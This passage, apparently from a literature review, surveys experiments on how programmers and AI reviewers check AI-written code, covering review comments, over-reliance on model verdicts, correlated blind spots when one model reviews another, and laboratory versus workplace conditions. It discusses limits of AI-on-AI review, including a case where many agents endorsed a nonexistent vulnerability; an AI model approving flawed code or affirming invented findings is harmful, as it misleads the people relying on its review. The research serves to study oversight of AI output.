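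Later models also made partly correct comments. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examined the explanations that five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5, gave when they correctly judged a program faulty. The explanations nearly always described the symptoms correctly, but identified the right type of bug only 38–75% of the time, depending on the model and problem set.

### Professional reviewers with and without comments

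In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how model-written review comments affect code reviewers. Their 29 participants, all but one of them working developers, reviewed small Java or Python programs such as a stopwatch and a to-do list. People had written the programs, and the researchers had planted 48 issues across 12 of them. Only 22% of the planted issues in Java and 36% of those in Python were functional defects. The rest made the code harder to maintain, so the experiment only partly measured whether reviewers could tell if code was correct.

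Reviewers worked without comments, with a review by GPT-4, or with a review that covered every planted issue. The researchers wrote the complete review but told participants that it was automatic, to simulate a perfect tool. Each condition had 24 reviews.

| | No comments | GPT-4's comments | Comments on every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
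| Mean time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Mean confidence (1–5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

With GPT-4's comments, reviewers reported about four more issues but found no more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated each issue's severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the extra ones that people found without help averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's extra ones averaged 1.6. The comments therefore mostly added minor points. Reviewers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, but Tufano and colleagues don't report how many of those were real, so the 89% figure doesn't show how well people recognized invented bugs.

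The comments did not save time. They may have slowed people down, but the differences in the table aren't significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings. A delay would make sense, because reviewers had to read each comment and check it against the code.

Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers looked mainly at the code GPT-4 had commented on. They base this partly on the finding that reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments wrote about fewer distinct lines, as the table shows. However, these reviewers all started from the same draft and kept most of it, so their reviews would overlap even if they had searched the rest of the code thoroughly.

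The planted issues give better evidence. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of them on average. If reviewers had kept these and found the rest at the same 50% rate as people without comments, they would have reached about 71%, but they reached only 50%. The 71% estimate assumes that the issues GPT-4 missed were no harder for people to find than the others, which may not be true.

The third condition suggests less narrowing. Reviewers who received every planted issue added about 5.6 others, nearly the same as the 5.7 found by reviewers without comments, who also found roughly two planted issues. (Neither calculation is in the paper.) Comments may have drawn attention away from serious problems in the GPT-4 condition, but the experiment did not track where people looked, so it can't show whether this happened.

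Tufano and colleagues recommend showing automatic comments only after a person has finished their own review, though they did not test this. It would prevent the comments from influencing the first reading, but it would also remove any chance of saving time.

### Comments next to a verdict

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 programmers and students to accept or reject nine changes that contributors had proposed to an open-source Python project. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change. Each participant saw three changes with only this recommendation, three with the recommendation and a list of review comments, and three with both of these plus highlighted passages and further explanations.

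| | Verdict only | Verdict and comments | Verdict, comments and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the verdict | 66.7% | 89.2% | 77.5% |
| Mean trust rating (1–5) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Mean time per change | 164 s | 148 s | 166 s |

The verdict always matched what the project's maintainers had decided, so agreeing with it counts as a correct decision here. Comments raised the share of correct decisions by more than 22 percentage points compared with a verdict alone (p = 0.0002 after correction), with no significant difference in time. This is the best evidence so far that comments by a second model can help people make the right decision, and the study used a newer model than Tufano and colleagues did.

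However, the AI's verdicts were always correct in this experiment, so someone who followed them all without reading the code would have scored 100%. If comments make any verdict more persuasive, they would also increase over-reliance when the verdict is wrong, and this experiment could not detect that. The experiment also had no condition without AI. A programming error in the random assignment made some changes appear more often in some conditions than in others, which could account for part of the difference.

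Adding explanations produced the highest trust but lower agreement than comments alone, although that drop was not significant after correction (p = 0.06). Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may have led people to examine the verdict more critically. One participant thought the AI's arguments contradicted its recommendation to reject a change, and accepted the change instead. Examining verdicts critically may be a good habit, but in this study every disagreement with the AI's verdict was a wrong decision. Gao and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with some flawed verdicts.

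Few other controlled experiments have tested how these comments affect human reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still relied on Tufano and colleagues' experiment for its warning about over-trust. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) proposed future studies of how AI-written changes affect reviewers and whether AI-to-AI review helps them.

### What current models catch

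Both experiments used models that are now old. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models without human reviewers. The models reviewed 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a Python web framework, and could read the surrounding code and run their own tests. All 90 changes had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard.

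At its high-effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes and rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones. The two smaller models accepted 27 and 28 of the wrong changes at the same setting. Most rejections of wrong changes named the defect that the stricter test checked.

These reviewers rarely rejected good code, but they approved many changes that were wrong. For a programmer who relies on such a tool, invented bugs may therefore be a smaller risk than assuming that code is correct because it drew no comments. However, the models had instructions to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or an important functional defect, so an ordinary list of comments could contain more false claims. Also, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so some of the apparent misses may have been reasonable approvals.

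AI review tools in everyday use produce many comments that don't affect correctness. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) report in *From Code Review to Code Critique* that AI reviewers at Meta commented too much on style and too little on correctness, security and performance, relative to human reviewers' priorities. Their alternative shows only the few passages that most need a person's attention.

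Programmers' responses to comments vary widely. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers at one company marked 73.8% of automatic comments as resolved. But *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted only 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those made by people. These rates measure different things across the two studies. None of them shows how many comments were right, and like acceptance rates for code, they can reflect habit as much as quality.

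### Do two models share blind spots?

A common objection to using one model to check another is that both may overlook the same errors. If the first model ignores the rule about ties because it misreads the request, a similar model may misread it in the same way and approve the code. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 suggestions wrong, and a reviewer misses 40% of errors in general. Four wrong suggestions should get through, but if the reviewer misses 80% of the errors this model tends to make, eight get through.

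*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were correlated, especially between models from the same developer and between models that were individually accurate. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but have a larger proportion of them in common. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reports that on one set of mostly multiple-choice tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options, models choosing randomly among the wrong ones would agree a third of the time. However, choosing the same wrong answer is different from failing to notice an error in finished code.

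*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output, though they corrected the same errors when these were presented as someone else's. This gap averaged 64.5%. Making a model continue with a word that signals a correction removed most of the gap, so the models could recognize the errors. A reviewer that is given the code in a new session, as if someone else had written it, might not have this problem.

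Song tested the choice of reviewer more directly, with 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each containing five planted errors. One review by the same Claude model in a new session and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the Claude model found 42.7% (p = 0.006). The two models' findings also overlapped less. Both models found 41.2% of the errors that at least one of them found, compared with 52.2% for two sessions of the Claude model.

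This seems to favor a reviewer from another developer, but two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer overall. On the code alone, the Claude model scored higher than the reviewers from other developers, and a cheaper model from another developer was no better than Claude at reviewing the whole set. Song also had to exclude one set of Claude reviews because its records might not have been the model's unedited output.

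A more basic limitation is that the errors were planted. A blind spot matters when a model overlooks the kind of mistake it makes itself, and the writing model did not make these mistakes. In a better test, two models would each write programs, researchers would collect the errors that occurred naturally, and both models would review both sets. If each model missed more of its own errors than the other model did, that would be good evidence of a blind spot shared by writer and reviewer. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) notes that none of the papers it reviewed had measured shared failures directly in this arrangement.

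A related worry is that models favor their own code. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points more often than a neutral model did. Much of this came from a preference for documented code, and Haiku stopped favoring its own solutions after the researchers removed differences in style. This is some evidence that models don't favor code because it is their own, but they could still miss the kinds of errors they tend to make.

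Models can also agree on an error that doesn't exist. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some instructed to argue against the claim, unanimously endorsed a supposed vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single test showed that the vulnerability didn't exist.

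## What the laboratory tasks can and cannot show

Nearly all the experiments so far used small tasks with a known right answer, so the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong. In everyday work, a company can count only the wrong suggestions its programmers catch, because nobody records the ones they miss. In a laboratory, researchers can also show everyone the same suggestions and change only the aid. But the tasks differ from daily work in several ways, some of which make an aid look more useful than it would be in practice.

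### How often the suggestions are wrong

The most important difference between laboratory tasks and everyday programming is probably how often the suggestions are wrong. Participants can do only a few tasks in a session of an hour or so, and if they never encounter an error, the study can't show whether the tool helps them catch one. Researchers therefore pick tasks that the model gets wrong.

| What participants judged | Share that was wrong | Mistake the experiment could not measure |
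|---|---|---|
| Code with live values, Bigram task | 5 of 5 | Under-reliance |
| Code with live values, Pandas task | 3 of 5 | None |
| Code after approving tests | 4 of 5 in each task | None |
| Code with uncertainty highlights | 3 of 3 | Under-reliance |
| Password code with a security warning | All | Under-reliance |
| Spreadsheet columns with helper columns | 2 of 4 | None |
| Generated postconditions | Half | None |
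| GPT-4o's verdicts with review comments | 0 of 9 | Over-reliance |

Current tools have no single error rate to compare with these. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 changes to public projects from December 2024 to July 2025. Developers later reverted 6.1% of the changes written by OpenAI's Codex agent, about half the rate for changes written by people. This rate understates errors because it leaves out those that reviewers had already rejected, that someone fixed without reverting the change, or that nobody has found. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one analysis that found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of Python files attributed to AI, and another in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests. In Shen, Zhang and Wang's set of agent-written changes to Django, 55 of 90 were wrong by a strict standard.

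Better models don't necessarily lower the rate of wrong suggestions, because people also give them harder work. But a programmer who accepts dozens of routine completions a day is unlikely to find four out of five of them wrong.

The postcondition experiment measured accuracy on right and wrong items separately, so its results can show how much the error rate matters. Participants in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* accepted 51.0% of the wrong postconditions and 73.9% of the right ones. For 1,000 items, those rates give the following (a calculation that is not in the paper):

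| | Half of the items wrong | One in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, accepted | 255 | 51 |
| Wrong, rejected | 245 | 49 |
| Right, accepted | 370 | 665 |
| Right, rejected | 130 | 235 |
| Share of accepted items that are wrong | 41% | 7% |
| Share of decisions that are correct | 61% | 71% |

When errors are rarer, the same people, judging equally well, accept far fewer wrong items as a share of everything they accept. But they still reject 26% of the right items. If one item in ten is wrong, then out of 1,000 items they reject 235 right ones to catch 49 wrong ones, while someone who accepted everything without reading it would be right 90% of the time. Checking this inaccurately is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong item does about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one (235/49 = 4.8). That is plausible for code that handles passwords, but less so for a line the programmer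 could retype in a few seconds.

The error rate of the suggestions can even determine whether an aid helps or hurts. Suppose an aid leads people to reject 20 percentage points more of the wrong suggestions, but also 10 points more of the right ones. Among 1,000 suggestions, half of them wrong, that means 100 more correct rejections and 50 fewer correct acceptances, a net gain of 50 correct decisions. If only one in ten is wrong, there are 20 more correct rejections and 90 fewer correct acceptances, a net loss of 70. Experiments that use only faulty code would show the 20-point gain but could not detect the loss among correct suggestions. They therefore probably overstate the benefit of any aid that works partly by making people suspicious, such as a warning or a note that the code came from a model.

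### Do people check less when errors are rare?

The table assumes that accuracy stays the same as errors become rarer, which is doubtful. According to the inequality from the maze studies, people check when *q* × *d* × *L* > *c*, where *q* is the chance that the suggestion is wrong. If *q* falls from 50% to 10% and nothing else changes, checking is worth only a fifth as much effort.

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when one in ten images or fewer contain one. *Reducing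 the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare.

One explanation is a *criterion shift*, in which people who seldom see a target demand stronger evidence before they report one, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examine this shift in a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Another explanation is that people's attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

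These explanations have different consequences for code. With a criterion shift, programmers might accept 71% of wrong items instead of 51%, and 88% of right ones instead of 74%. Under the standard model of such decisions, both pairs of rates reflect about the same ability to tell right items from wrong ones. If one item in ten is wrong, programmers would then accept 71 wrong items per thousand instead of 51, but reject only 108 right ones instead of 235. More errors would get through, but 82% of decisions would be correct instead of 71%, a benefit that wandering attention would not bring.

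Neither effect is certain to apply to programming. Looking for a shape in an image takes seconds, while judging a function takes minutes of reasoning. A direct test would compare how reviewers judge the same faulty code when many of the other pieces are faulty and when few are, but none of the experiments on code described here did this. The closest evidence concerns where an error appears in a review. *First Come First Served* (2022) had 106 people review a code change with two defects in different files, and varied which file came first. Reviewers found an unhandled corner case 61% of the time when it came first and 36% when it came last. For a missing `break` statement, the figures were 52% and 43%, a difference that was not significant. The study suggests that attention declines during a single review, but it does not show what happens over weeks of reviewing mostly correct code.

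Laboratory participants are therefore probably more alert than programmers at work, so the experiments may understate everyday over-reliance. An aid that draws attention to a likely error, such as a well-placed highlight, might also help a bored programmer more than an alert participant. But if AI suggestions contained fewer errors at work than in the experiments, a larger share of the highlights would be false alarms, as happens with security warnings.

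### Short code and complete instructions

Most tasks involved a single function or a short program. Anaya González and colleagues designed each HILDE task so that participants could solve it in at most four exchanges with the model. Ferdowsi and colleagues used only self-contained tasks because of LEAP's limits.

Real changes are often larger than laboratory tasks, and reviewers miss more in them. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that let one through. Reviewers were less likely to identify a defect when the change covered more directories or when they had done more reviews overall. The paper recommends balancing workloads to avoid fatigue. These are correlations, and changes that span many directories may also contain subtler defects. But together with the results on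 file order, they suggest that small tasks overstate how many errors people catch, with or without an aid.

Whether an aid helps more or less on larger tasks depends on how it works. Live values probably lose some of their advantage in a program with thousands of intermediate values, as ColDeco's extra columns did in a spreadsheet. Aids that show people where to look may become more useful, because reading everything takes longer. In the maze studies, a highlighted path reduced over-reliance only on the largest maze, so testing only small mazes would not have shown this benefit.

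Laboratory tasks also come with a written description of what the code should do, because researchers need one to score the answers. At work, the description is often incomplete, or a colleague knows it but has not written it down. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which analyzes what practitioners write about code review, reports that reviewers of AI code often have to reconstruct its purpose before they can check it.

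Security experiments show how much an explicit requirement can matter. In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, only 2 of 20 students who had not been told about security tried to store passwords securely. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, none of the participants who had not been told about security thought the task required a secure solution. A task that lists every requirement therefore probably overstates how many errors people would notice at work, particularly errors involving unstated requirements.

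Complete instructions can also hide some of the benefit of aids like TiCoder and Aporia, which ask programmers what they want, because the instructions already provide the answers. But TiCoder's tests may also have helped because participants hadn't written the request themselves. It's hard to tell which effect is larger.

### Time limits and first impressions

Most of these experiments stopped people after 10 to 15 minutes per task. A time limit makes conditions comparable and keeps one slow participant from dominating an average, but it also counts people who needed more time as having failed. Many of the failures in the live-values and highlighting experiments came from people running out of time. Time limits therefore tend to exaggerate how much a time-saving aid improves decisions.

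A time limit understates the time an aid saves when people without the aid would need longer than the limit. If someone would need 16 minutes without the aid and 9 with it, a study with a ten-minute limit would record a saving of one minute instead of seven.

Programmers at work also face pressures that the laboratory leaves out. Latif and colleagues observed one developer accept code he had doubts about because he had already paid for the tokens. "If I abandon this output, all the tokens will be wasted," he said, adding that he would fix any bugs later. Participants in the experiments could discard a suggestion for free, so they may have rejected doubtful code more readily than they would at work.

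Participants were usually new to the aid. In the HILDE study, they had a ten-minute tutorial and then did two tasks with the tool. This can understate an aid's value, because people haven't yet learned when to use it. One participant in the live-values study said that next time they would preview the suggestions sooner, because they had concentrated too much on whether the code resembled their own solution. Seven of that study's 17 participants had never used an AI assistant. But people may pay less attention to warnings and highlights over time, so a short session probably overstates their long-term benefit. It may understate the long-term benefit of live values, which people consult when they want them.

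### Students and experienced developers

Most participants in the live-values and HILDE experiments were students, who may check code less thoroughly than professionals. In Latif and colleagues' survey, between 9.7% and 12.9% of developers in the groups with up to seven years' experience said they read every line of AI code before running it, compared with 50.0% of those with 8 to 15 years and 53.3% of those with more. If these reports are accurate, an aid that makes people look more closely at code would help senior developers less, and student samples exaggerate its benefit.

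However, careful reading may not lead to better judgments. Experience did not predict accuracy in the postcondition experiment, and about a third of the freelancers whom Naiakshina and colleagues notified about insecure advice still accepted a weak solution. Freelancers who were not told about security also behaved much like students. In Yardim and colleagues' study, only 6 of the 38 working programs from such freelancers hashed the password at first, and in the student study, 2 of 20 students tried to secure it. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted slightly different things several years apart. Using students as participants is probably a smaller problem than using mostly faulty code.

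### Testing a bundle that the researchers built

Several aids, including TiCoder and HILDE, combined features that could each have helped. Comparing such a tool with a plainer assistant is a fair test of the whole tool, which may be all a company needs when deciding whether to install HILDE. But the result overstates what any one feature would do alone, and highlights are the feature that other tools are most likely to copy.

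Session logs give a little evidence about which of HILDE's features helped. Participants made about nine in ten of their deliberate security repairs by choosing an offered alternative rather than writing a new prompt. The alternatives were probably important, but participants might not have opened them without the highlights or understood them without the explanations. The live-values experiment is easier to interpret because both groups used the same editor and suggestions and differed only in how they could see what the code did.

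In most of these experiments, the researchers tested an aid they had built themselves, since nobody else has a working copy of a new prototype. They also choose the tasks, design the control condition and often judge the outcomes, all of which can favor the aid without any dishonesty. In studies with only 15 or 20 participants, a measured difference must also be large to reach statistical significance, so the significant results tend to overstate the true effect.

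The researchers took some precautions against bias. Anaya González and colleagues called the two tools "Assistant-1" and "Assistant-2" so that the names would not reveal which one they hoped would do better. Two of the researchers counted the vulnerabilities independently. The researchers who ran the highlighting and postcondition studies registered their main hypotheses in advance. Researchers have also published results that went against their own ideas. ColDeco's designers reported that helper columns did not improve decisions, and one of the researchers who had proposed generated postconditions helped show that people judge such postconditions poorly.

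Replication by other teams would be more convincing than any of these precautions, and the wider literature doesn't make up for the lack of it. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found that they are hard to combine because their tasks, measures and methods differ.

### How people check code in 2026

An experiment is more informative if its control condition resembles what people would otherwise do. Latif and colleagues' November 2026 survey gives some idea of what developers do with AI code. A quarter said they read every line before running it, 44.8% said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skimmed it or ran it immediately. Nearly three times as many said they checked the code by running it as said they used unit tests.

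The 527 researchers in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, a study from September 2026, reported fewer checks than the developers in the first study. Only about half described running the code, and 2% mentioned review by another person. Some of the gap probably comes from the question formats. The developers ticked methods on a list, which makes it easy to claim a habit. The researchers described one recent task in their own words, so the study missed any check that seemed too obvious to mention. The second survey also dates from mid-2025, before the latest agents.

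Both surveys suggest that running the code is the most common check and that tests are much less common. The control conditions in the live-values and TiCoder experiments were therefore fairly realistic. The first was an editor with a Run button, and in the second, people had no tests unless they wrote their own. The postcondition survey was less realistic, because participants could not run anything.

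The surveys also support one of the more worrying laboratory results. In the postcondition experiment, people were about equally confident whether their judgments were right or wrong. Similarly, the surveyed researchers' confidence in their evaluation of AI code was not reliably related to how they had checked it. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. Even developers who distrust AI code may not check it consistently. Garousi and colleagues quote an industry report in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code, but fewer than half consistently verified it.

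### Reviewing a large change from an agent

The biggest gap between the experiments and current practice is that much AI code no longer arrives as a suggestion in an editor. Instead, an agent submits its edits as a *pull request*, a proposed change that someone must approve before it becomes part of the project. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites an estimate that 22–29% of 128,018 active projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, had adopted coding agents by February 2026. One developer in Latif and colleagues' study said that Claude writes each feature, tests it and opens the pull request, and that he then checks the result by hand and merges it.

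Agents don't always supply tests. An earlier study summarized in *Testing with Coding Agents* found tests in about two-fifths of pull requests, whether or not an agent had taken part. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, found that agents' pull requests with tests were larger and took longer to complete than those without, but maintainers merged both at similar rates. Agents may include tests mainly with harder changes, so the similar merge rates don't show that maintainers ignore tests.

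Practitioners in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* describe the size of reviews as one of their difficulties. One called reviewing 5,000 lines of AI-generated code after the fact "miserable." Others said that polished code makes reviewers less vigilant, and that senior developers approve code that looks idiomatic but contains subtle bugs. Some had instead become more suspicious and treated the agent like an overconfident junior colleague. The people who post these opinions may not be typical, but the opinions are consistent with the evidence on large reviews.

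Some laboratory findings should carry over to agents better than others. Nobody will step through the runtime values of 5,000 lines of code or read every highlight in that code. But a single test, assertion or design question is about the same size in a large project as in an experiment, so the findings on judging these may still apply. The number of items to judge will differ, however. Suppose an agent's change contains 20 assertions, two of them wrong, and a reviewer judges them as accurately as participants judged postconditions. The reviewer would catch both wrong ones only 24% of the time (0.49 × 0.49) and would reject about five of the 18 right ones. Even this may be optimistic, because Kaufman and colleagues expect people to do worse on more complex code than on the short functions in their study.

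### What a field experiment would need

None of the experiments described here randomly assigned programmers to use a validation aid in their own work. The nearest evidence from everyday use predates current agents. *The effectiveness of security interventions on GitHub* examines the security alerts that GitHub began showing developers in 2017 and the features that followed. All had a significant positive effect on security, though its size varied greatly. The result is encouraging for warnings because it comes from real projects, but developers were not randomly assigned to receive the alerts, and the study was not about AI suggestions.

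*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) notes industry claims that AI review tools can handle 80% of pull requests in open-source projects without a person. It reports limited evidence on how the quality of the tools' feedback affects those pull requests.

Productivity research suggests that laboratory results may not hold in everyday programming. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites a controlled experiment in which developers finished a task substantially faster with Copilot, and a field experiment in which AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers. The tools and participants also differed, so the setting may not fully explain the contrast. But the field experiment shows that researchers can run experiments on developers' real work.

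A field experiment on validation would be harder, because nobody would know which of the accepted changes were wrong. Researchers could wait for bug reports and reverts, but that would take months and miss some errors. They could also plant errors. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a programming course that inserted small, realistic bugs into AI-written code so that students would learn to check it. The study covered 2,636 student sessions, so the method works on a large scale. In a company, the tool would have to reveal each planted bug before the code reached users. Planting bugs would also raise the error rate, so researchers would have to keep them rare enough that programmers did not check more carefully than usual.
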